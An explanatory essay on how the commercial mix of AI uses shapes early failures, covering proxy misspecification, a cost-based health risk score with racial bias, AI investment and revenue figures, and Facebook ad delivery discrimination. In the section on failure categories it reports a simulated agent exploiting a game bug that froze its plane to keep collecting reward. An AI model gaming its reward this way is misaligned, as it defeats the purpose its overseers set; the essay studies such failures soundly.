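# How the commercial mix of AI applications shapes which failures appear first

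## The question and the ideas it needs

Firms and public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) for particular jobs. Advertisers pay for clicks, trading firms for profit, police forces for names matched to faces, and software companies for code that passes its tests. The deployer is the firm or agency that uses a system and chooses what to reward it for. It can seldom measure directly whether it is getting what it wants, so it relies on something it can count. The commercial mix is the share of AI investment, revenue or use that goes to each kind of application (the three measures give different shares). Because deployers count different things in different applications, the mix may shape which AI failures people encounter first.

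That suspicion contains two claims. The first is that different commercial uses produce different failures, so that a system rewarded for clicks goes wrong differently from a system rewarded for matches. The second is that failures seen early in one line of business predict those of later, more general systems. Either claim could be true without the other. Each business might have its own kind of failure that doesn't recur in later systems. Or early failures might predict later ones for reasons that have little to do with commerce, for instance because all complicated software breaks in similar ways.

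"First" also needs a definition, because the first failure could be the one that happens earliest, the one people notice earliest, or the one that enters a public record earliest. These events can be far apart in time. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals ran the program before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and could not see the overall pattern, so the program was already failing before the evaluation revealed it.

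### Proxies and how they miss

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its deployer wants, such as clicks in place of usefulness. Objective misspecification is the gap between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely: a reward is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the designer would rank outcomes. A proxy that is off by a constant does no damage, because it still ranks outcomes correctly. Damage requires at least one pair of outcomes where the proxy favours the one the deployer would reject. The paper applies this definition to language models, where human ratings, ratings by another model and automatic tests all serve as proxies.

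Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors into three types, which they illustrate with road traffic.

- **Wrong weights** (they call it misweighting). The proxy contains everything the designer cares about, in the wrong proportions. A traffic controller meant to cut both commuting time and hard acceleration might count acceleration too lightly and so burn too much fuel. A more domestic case is a courier firm that scores drivers on speed and on intact parcels, but lets ten saved minutes cancel out a broken vase.
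- **Wrong concept** (ontological misspecification). The proxy captures the same idea through a different quantity. Congestion can mean long commutes or low average speed, and the two usually move together. But a controller can raise average speed by stopping a car from ever joining the motorway, which leaves its passengers stuck on the ramp. A school that judges reading by the number of library books borrowed makes the same kind of mistake.
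- **Too narrow a scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push the queues into side streets, much as a child told to tidy the living room may move the toys to the hall.

A proxy can cause trouble even when it correlates well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in simulation. Five of them lowered the true reward, four in sudden shifts as the systems grew more capable, yet in most of the cases they tested the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. Such a correlation is measured over the situations that usually arise, but optimising the proxy pushes a system towards unusual ones.

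### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Economists have studied this problem in human employees. In a 1991 article, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a bonus for a measurable task shifts effort to it from the others. In their best-known example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores has less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. They concluded that a flat wage with no bonus may be the best contract when an important task is hard to measure. The bonus does no such harm when doing the measured task well helps with the others.

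A teacher on a flat wage will probably still do some of the unmeasured work out of habit or conscience, but an optimising program has neither. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what such a program does. In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. A cost *C* also rises with each attribute and may not exceed a fixed limit, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives the system a proxy that includes only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the system improves the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

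Their opening theorem is that if this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, use the freed resources on a counted attribute, and raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor can be acceptable if the floor is high enough. A further theorem gives two conditions under which utility instead ends below any chosen level. First, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, the states that are both feasible and reasonably good must form a bounded region (strictly, a compact set), which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The usual reason for this is diminishing returns, where the tenth unit of something is worth less than the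 first but requires giving up at least as much of everything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. The table follows such a feed from an illustrative starting point, and no attribute can fall below zero.

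| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score climbs throughout, while total utility rises to its maximum and then falls below where it began. A deployer who checked early would find the proxy working as hoped, and businesses probably come to rely on many proxies this way.

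The weakest assumption when applying this to real companies is that nobody ever changes the proxy, since firms often revise their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help. If the person regularly resets the proxy to whatever matters most at that moment, each round can be guaranteed to be an improvement, but only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between resets. Holding the omitted attributes fixed also works, though someone has to know what they are. Another questionable assumption is that a single person's utility covers everything of value. A company selling advertisements may have no stake in community well-being, in which case it has no reason to reset the proxy.

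### A worked case: predicting cost in place of need

The best-documented real example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to score patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outsiders rarely get to one such algorithm's inputs, outputs and training objective, together with data on the patients' later health.

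The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted next year's medical spending. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is a wrong-concept error. The choice looked reasonable because sicker people cost more on average and insurance claims record costs neatly.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8). The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

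The algorithm's predictions of cost showed little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, working hours and distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate Black patients' illness, even though the manufacturer had left race out of the inputs.

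To test whether cost was the best target available, the researchers trained new versions that differed only in what they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The version trained on chronic conditions was still fairly good at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the version trained to predict cost. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but their judgment corrected little. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

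The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. Checking a target has also become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that can pick the less biased target using about a thousand patient records, and *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes that developers audit every proxy before deployment by asking what it measures, and for whom.

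The law has changed too, but it addresses the problem only indirectly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires the health organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The 2019 algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to look at it, but its fault lay in its target rather than in the inputs that trigger the duty to search. The US health department, HHS (2026), announced in June that a federal court had struck down the wider rule's gender-identity provisions and that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

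Some patients are still chosen for extra care by predicted cost. UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, began doing this in December 2024 for its Medicare Advantage patients, according to its trial listing, *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model*. These patients belong to privately run plans within the federal insurance scheme for older people. Each month investigators take the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs, offer places to 250 at random and keep the others waiting for ten months. The trial should show whether the programme helps patients with high predicted costs, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs had a better claim to the places, because those patients never enter it.

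UCLA Health says the programme's goal is to reduce the use of care. Predicted cost fits that goal much more closely, so whether it is a misspecified objective depends on what the deployer wants to achieve.

### Whose objective failed

Three kinds of failure are worth keeping apart in every case.

- **Objective misspecification**: the system does what it was told, and its deployer wanted something else.
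- **External harm**: the system serves its deployer's objective well, and other people bear the damage.
- **Implementation fault**: the objective was sound, and broken code or a faulty installation caused the failure.

A rough way to classify a failure is to ask what would fix it. If correcting the code or the installation would end the problem, it was an implementation fault. If the code works as written but the deployer, once told of the problem, would want a different target for its own reasons, the objective was misspecified. If the deployer would not care, the harm is external. By this test the health score of 2019 was mainly misspecified, since its stated purpose was to find need and its manufacturer took part in changing the target. For a buyer who cared only about next year's bills, the same software with the same scores would be a case of external harm. Obermeyer and colleagues grant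 that cutting costs was part of the programme's aim, so the case is partly mixed.

The distinction matters for both claims under test. A deployer has its own motive to find and fix a misspecified objective, so such failures should tend to shrink once someone notices them. External harms can persist even when they are publicly known, until a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes them expensive for the deployer. An external harm is also evidence of what a particular business gains by ignoring it, which may be of little use in predicting how a more general system would behave under a different owner.

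Some failures don't fit neatly into one of the three categories. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a program playing an aeroplane game earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some versions found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it kept earning reward. This failure depended on both the bug and an objective that rewarded exploiting it. Plain inaccuracy, like that of the sepsis alerts, fits none of the three categories well unless someone chose the wrong measure of accuracy.

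Proxies also differ in how much optimisation it takes to make them fail. The feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example gets better before it gets worse, while the health score ranked patients wrongly from its first day, without hard optimisation. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes systems that push a metric too far from those that absorb biased data or never aim at fairness, and calls the latter "more basic failures of system design". Basic failures can appear in weak systems, but failures of over-optimisation may stay hidden until a system is strong enough to produce them, which makes it harder to forecast later failures from early cases.

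### Why the first failure on record may come from a small business

Suppose that the commercial mix did settle how often each kind of AI failure happens. The public record could still show them in a different order. A simple model makes the point:

recorded failures per day = uses per day × failures per use × chance that someone reports a failure

Take two lines of business that start on the same day. The figures are invented.

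| | Large domain | Small domain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a report | 1% | 50% |
| Recorded failures per day | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a record | 100 days | 20 days |

The large domain has a thousand times the use of the small one and ten times the failures. Its first failure probably comes on the first or second day, whereas the small domain's takes ten days on average. But only 1% of the large domain's failures are reported, so the small domain is still likely to have the first recorded failure. If failures arrive at random, the odds are five to one in its favour. The odds would be even if 5% of the large domain's failures were reported. If the large domain had started operating 80 days earlier, the expected dates of the first recorded failures would be the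 same.

The commercial mix, measured by use, appears in this equation only as the number of uses. The deployer's choice of proxy affects the failure rate, and the chance of a report depends mostly on who gets hurt and whether they can tell. A man arrested because of a false face match knows about it the same day, and his lawyer has a reason to document it, but a woman who never saw a job advertisement doesn't know she missed it and so can't report it.

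The model treats failures as separate events, which is often wrong for a misspecified objective. Such an objective biases every use of the system in the same direction, and no single patient's score looks like an error. Finding the fault in the health score took an audit of nearly 50,000 patients, and a database that counts events could record it all as one incident.

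## Where AI money is invested and earned

Among AI applications, advertising ranks near the bottom in the money its start-ups raise but at the top in what customers pay. Businesses spend more on coding tools than on any other kind of AI application, yet a leading set of investment statistics has no category for them.

### Start-up funding

Investors put $344.7 billion of private money into AI companies worldwide in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. This figure includes funding such as venture capital and private equity, and covers AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Takeovers, minority stakes and public share offerings bring the total to $581.7 billion, but the *AI Index Report* breaks down only the private investment by purpose. It uses 25 focus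 areas, ten of which appear here.

| Focus area | Private investment, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9.2% |
| Medical and health care | $11.8 billion | 3.4% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2.3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2.3% |
| Fintech (financial technology) | $6.5 billion | 1.9% |
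| Defence | $5.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Retail | $4.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Accounting and finance | $2.6 billion | 0.8% |
| Marketing and digital advertising | $2.5 billion | 0.7% |

Only human-resources software, education software and drones attracted less than marketing and advertising.

The largest category holds two-fifths of the money but is the least informative here, because that money isn't tied to a particular paying use. A company that trains a general model may sell it to programmers, advertisers and police forces alike. A few very large deals also dominate the total. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in a single round, more than any focus area except the largest received all year. The 25 figures add up to about $309 billion, some $36 billion short of the total.

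Several of the uses most relevant to early failures, including surveillance, chat assistants and coding tools, have no category. A start-up selling face recognition to police might appear under defence, cybersecurity or something else. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in one round in November 2025, nearly as much as all marketing and advertising start-ups together raised that year.

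The data also leave out most state funding. China's government invests through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Recorded private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025 comes to $131.8 billion, so the omitted state funding may well be larger.

The other large omission is what established companies spend on themselves. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had capital expenditures of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is about fourteen times what marketing and advertising start-ups raised in all of 2025. Much of it pays for AI infrastructure that serves all of Meta's products, so it should not be described as investment in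 advertising. It would not appear in the focus areas, however, because none of it is a start-up funding round.

### Advertising revenue

Meta's advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the same quarter, nearly 98% of the $64.6 billion in total revenue that Meta (2026) reported. At that rate, Meta takes in $2.5 billion, the start-ups' funding for a year, in under four days.

Google is larger still. Its advertising revenue was $82.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 72% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, a stockbroker's copy of the company's release. Search and related services accounted for $63.1 billion of that, and YouTube and partner websites for the rest. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts search revenue at $63.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026,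 12% more than a year earlier.

Advertising looks tiny when measured by start-up funding and huge when measured by revenue, mainly because its dominant firms can now fund themselves from earnings. Investors also fund what they expect to grow, and they have little reason to back a newcomer against two companies that already hold the audience and the data.

The revenue figures are also limited because they measure the revenue of businesses that use AI, not how much AI contributes to it. Companies sold advertisements long before software chose who would see them, and Meta and Google would still sell some if their software were much worse. Their accounts don't show how much less they would earn. They do show that a very large business depends on automated choices about which advertisement to show to whom, and that the firms can afford to keep improving those choices.

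The accounts also show that advertisers pay for clicks and views. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the cost of each click rose 4%. Compounded, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue. *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more advertisements at a 14% higher average price, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue. Both companies' advertising revenue therefore depends directly on clicks or views, which are proxies for customers' interest.

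Ranking the posts in a social media feed brings in no revenue directly, because users pay nothing. An average of 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps each day in September 2026, and advertisers paid for the service. The feed earns money by holding people's attention long enough to show them advertisements, so the natural measure for the company is engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

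External harm can eventually cost a company money too. Meta's third-quarter costs included a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. The charge equals about 16% of one quarter's advertising revenue, and Meta still made an operating profit of $13.0 billion.

### How the AI developers earn their money

Companies that develop general AI models have a different mix of customers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, compared with $11.56 billion in the second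 quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. These figures are unaudited.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from usage-based payments, about 80% of its revenue, and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. These figures come from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 about the October version of Anthropic's prospectus. The subscriptions include business plans, so individuals must have contributed less than a fifth of revenue. About 48% of revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

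Anthropic's accounts don't give a separate total for coding, but they strongly suggest that it brings in substantial revenue. In the third quarter, people on the company's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code, its coding agent, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The heaviest-spending 5% of those who did use it cost about twenty times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, and each round uses more computing than a typical exchange with a chatbot. Anthropic counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense.

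A software company wants working code, but Anthropic earns mostly by the volume of text its models process, so a customer whose agent fails nine times before it succeeds pays for all ten attempts. Competition limits how far a seller can profit from this waste, since customers can compare costs and switch. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with the previous version (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

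OpenAI's finances are harder to establish because it need not publish accounts like Anthropic's until its own share offering, which it has reportedly put off until 2027. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, access to its models for other companies' software, and a coding agent called Codex, and ChatGPT now carries advertising. Stanford HAI reproduces an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion in early 2026. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.) Epoch AI works from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI advises treating the results as directional rather than exact.

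Anthropic's filings now make it possible to check the method. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic at about the same time was $19 billion. The filings imply first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion, or $18.9 billion a year. The agreement is partly luck, because revenue was rising steeply within the quarter, but it makes the OpenAI figure more believable.

In July, a later estimate in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue comes to $46 billion a year and its third-quarter revenue to $68 billion, so OpenAI's part was probably between $32 billion and $54 billion. The source is fallible, as the profit of over $1 billion in its title turned out to be an operating loss of $567 million. None of these estimates splits OpenAI's revenue between chat, coding and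 advertising, the split that would matter most here.

### What businesses buy

The most detailed breakdown by application comes from *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly report on business spending. It estimates that businesses worldwide were spending $176.8 billion a year on generative AI by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Applications accounted for $77.3 billion of this, and the rest went to things like direct access to models. Coding took $34.0 billion and chatbots $25.0 billion, leaving less than a quarter of application spending for everything else. Claude Code and Codex alone took about $24 billion.

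Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that the market is large and that Anthropic leads it. Its report supports both beliefs. The report also gives its figures more precisely than its evidence justifies. Its headline totals are global, but it draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers, all in the United States, according to a Chinese business newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

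Menlo's estimates can be partly checked against Anthropic's accounts. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion a year from businesses. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, or 55% of that total, which leaves room for the other two companies. The overall scale of the estimate therefore looks plausible. The accounts don't show how revenue divides between coding and other uses, so that split depends on Menlo's estimate alone.

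Independent evidence suggests that heavy spending on coding comes from a minority of firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published in August, found that about two in ten organisations, and 31% of larger enterprises, were rolling out coding agents at scale. All three authors work for the consultancy McKinsey, which has reasons to promote AI but no obvious reason to favour coding.

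### Does money go where results can be verified?

Menlo explains the concentration by saying that coding and chatbots offer agents an environment to act in, workflows to learn and "results they can verify". A coding agent can run tests and correct itself, whereas a program that writes a job advertisement has no such check. If Menlo is right, this matters for the link between commerce and failure, because an automatic check is a proxy for good work. Investment would go towards uses where such a proxy is available, and developers would optimise hardest there.

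Some of the evidence fits the idea that AI money goes where results are easy to check. Spending on coding reached 7.7 times its 2025 level, compared with about three times for chatbots. Businesses spend only $1.2 billion on marketing applications and $0.9 billion on human-resources applications, where judgments of quality are more subjective. Stanford HAI's review of productivity studies concludes that gains are largest in structured work whose output is easy to monitor. Advertising, which Menlo doesn't count, also fits, because advertisers can see clicks within seconds.

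But chatbots, the second-largest application, fit the theory poorly, because a test suite can't check a meeting summary or advice about a difficult colleague. Marketing also fits poorly. The productivity studies found a 50% gain in marketing output, compared with 26% in software development. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 67% of respondents who used AI in marketing and sales associated it with higher revenue, the highest share for any function. Marketing departments evidently believe they can measure a benefit, yet they buy little specialised software. They may be using general chatbots instead, so that their spending is counted in another category.

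Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and coding agents process a lot of text. If the monthly bill per person is twenty times higher, coding would top the table even if its results were no easier to check than those of other applications. The two explanations overlap, because an agent can only work unattended for hours if it gets feedback on its progress. Verifiability probably helps explain why coding grew fastest, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Menlo's data can't isolate its effect, because three conditions are bundled together and there are only a handful of categories to compare.

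### Use without payment

AI uses for coding and marketing are much closer in reported adoption than in spending. In 2025, 58% of respondents in technology companies reported using AI for software engineering, and 51% in consumer goods and retail reported using it for marketing and sales. Menlo estimates that spending on coding is 28 times spending on marketing.

Models that anyone can download handle 19% of the text that US businesses process with AI but receive 4% of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Failures that depend on how often people use a model would follow its share of the text, while the developer's incentive to fix them would follow its share of the spending.

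Revenue figures capture consumer use least well, because most of the tools are free or nearly free. One study asked US adults how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. Scaled to the whole country, the answers came to $172 billion a year by early 2026. The average user wanted $125 but the median user wanted only $11.40, so a small number of enthusiasts account for most of the total. For chat assistants in particular, revenue is a poor guide to how many people might encounter a failure.

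### Trading and surveillance

Automated trading and police surveillance have produced some of the best-known AI failures, but no spending figure for either is reliable enough to rank. The investment data report only broader categories that may include such companies. "Fintech" and "accounting and finance" together received $9.1 billion in 2025, but those categories also cover payment apps, lending software and bookkeeping. Even if the whole sum had gone to trading, it would be under 3% of private AI investment.

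The real figure for trading is probably larger and impossible to determine. A firm with a profitable trading program has good reason to keep it rather than sell it, so the program generates no software sales. It earns trading profits, which also depend on the firm's capital and the state of the market. Firms that build their own systems also don't need to raise money as AI start-ups.

Public bodies are the usual customers for surveillance AI, and their purchases are spread across many budgets. Defence received $5.3 billion in private investment and drones $1.4 billion, but much of that has nothing to do with policing. The Chinese guidance funds may have supported surveillance companies on a large scale, but the $184 billion estimate has no breakdown that would show it. Even an exact total would be a weak guide to harm, because one software licence may cover thousands of face searches, any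 of which could lead police to jail the wrong person.

The money figures in the table below cover different periods and use different definitions, so they support only rough comparisons between domains. The last column lists the measures a payer can most easily use, though the payer may also care about others.

| Domain | Private investment in 2025, from Stanford HAI | Revenue or spending | What the payer measures |
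|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $2.5 billion, including marketing | Meta: $63.1 billion in one quarter of 2026. Google: $82.3 billion in one quarter of 2025 | Clicks, views and resulting sales |
| Social media feeds | No category | Advertisers pay, as above | Engagement |
| Automated trading | No category; some part of fintech and of accounting and finance | No reliable total | Profit, and the price and speed of trades |
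| Police and state surveillance | No category | No reliable total | Matches, alerts and arrests |
| Health care | $11.8 billion | $3.7 billion a year, excluding the AI developers' own products, from Menlo Ventures | Costs, and use of care |
| Chat assistants | No category | $25.0 billion a year from businesses, from Menlo Ventures; consumer payments are extra | User ratings, continued use and renewals |
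| Coding agents | No category | $34.0 billion a year, from Menlo Ventures | Passed tests and completed tasks |

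## Advertisement delivery on Facebook

An advertiser can specify which Facebook users are eligible to see its advertisement, a step known as targeting. Facebook's software then uses predictions of who will click to choose which of those users see it, a step known as delivery. These predictions contributed to two well-documented failures. Job and housing advertisements reached lopsided audiences, and people who clicked on a scam advertisement tended to see more of them.

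### How an advertisement wins a place

An advertiser supplies a text, a picture and a link, and describes its intended audience. It also chooses a goal, such as views, clicks or sales, and sets a budget. Meta's software then usually bids on the advertiser's behalf.

Each time there is room for an advertisement on a user's screen, the software holds an auction among all the advertisements whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score, which Meta calls its total value:

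total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will take that action. Multiplying the two gives roughly what Meta's developer guide, *Bidding overview*, calls an effective bid. For example, a $2 bid for a click with a 1% chance is worth two cents. The quality score is a separate estimate of the quality of the advertisement's content. The advertisement with the highest total value normally wins, although the software also spaces out repeats from the same advertiser and spreads each budget over the length of the campaign.

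Suppose a timber company with a job to fill and a shop selling running shoes both want to reach two users, Ann and Tom. The figures are invented.

| User | Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Timber job | $2.00 | 1.4% | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Ann | Running shoes | $1.00 | 3.0% | 0.004 | **0.034** |
| Tom | Timber job | $2.00 | 2.0% | 0.005 | **0.045** |
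| Tom | Running shoes | $1.00 | 3.0% | 0.004 | 0.034 |

Ann sees the shoe advertisement, although the shop bid half as much as the timber company, because the software predicts that she is more than twice as likely to click on it as on the timber company's job advertisement. Tom sees the job advertisement. The software rated Ann only somewhat less likely than Tom to click on it, but each auction has one winner, so only Tom learns of the vacancy. The advertisers competing for real users keep changing, which makes the cut-off less sharp, but a modest gap in predictions can still become a large gap in who sees which advertisements.

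Neither the timber company nor Meta mentioned sex, but if men clicked more often on similar advertisements in the past, that alone could lower the predicted chance that Ann will click.

### Who saw the jobs

The US housing department sued Facebook in March 2019 over discrimination in housing advertisements. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that ad delivery played any part. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization* by spending more than $8,500 on their own advertisements and recording who saw them.

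Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their audience but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded the records of about 900,000 White voters from one group of television regions and about 890,000 Black voters from another. Facebook reports the region where people see an advertisement, so the researchers could infer a viewer's likely race from the region. About a tenth of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions and gave no information about race.

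The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job to this one audience at the same time, with the same bidding strategy and with clicks as the goal. Each job had five versions of its advertisement, which pictured a Black man, a Black woman, a White man, a White woman or nobody. Together, the timber advertisements reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% White, while the janitor advertisements reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and advertisements for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

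The audiences for housing advertisements varied little by sex but clearly by race. The estimated White share ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping which regions supplied the Black and White voters, so that they would not mistake the effects of local property markets for racial differences in delivery.

The evidence comes from comparing the advertisements with each other, because any one of these percentages could reflect differences in how many Black and White voters use Facebook and when. All the job advertisements faced the same competition for the same people at the same time, so their audiences should have been similar if content made no difference.

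Ali and colleagues ran advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics to test how content affects who sees an advertisement. The audiences differed from the start, before many users could have reacted. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, even though men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

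Next they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but the image data was still in the file. They offered these advertisements to all US adults. The audience was 58% male for the "masculine" squares and 44% male for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have told the squares apart, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures itself and using them to predict who would respond.

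The advertiser's budget had a separate effect. When the researchers ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% male at the lowest budgets to under 45% male at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers bid more for women, so campaigns with small budgets lose the auctions to reach them. Delivery would therefore have been uneven even with the predictions switched off.

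The study covered only the researchers' own advertisements, and those for other timber jobs may have reached different people. It also measured who saw an advertisement, not who would have applied or been hired. But someone who never sees a vacancy can't click on it, so the software gets little data that could correct a wrong prediction about her.

### The settlement and its remedy

When it settled earlier lawsuits, Facebook had already agreed to stop advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from choosing their audience by age, sex or postcode. That reform changed targeting but not delivery. Ali and colleagues pointed out that it may even have made delivery matter more, because a broader audience gives the software more people to choose among.

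In June 2022 the US government sued Meta and settled the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered Meta's targeting options, its tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and its delivery software. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, and paid $115,054, the most the law allowed and about what its advertising brings in every 15 seconds at its 2026 rate. The more demanding condition was that Meta build a delivery system for housing advertisements that the department would accept.

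The result was the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertising views that the intended audience received in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but women receive 60% of an advertisement's views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the advertisement's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

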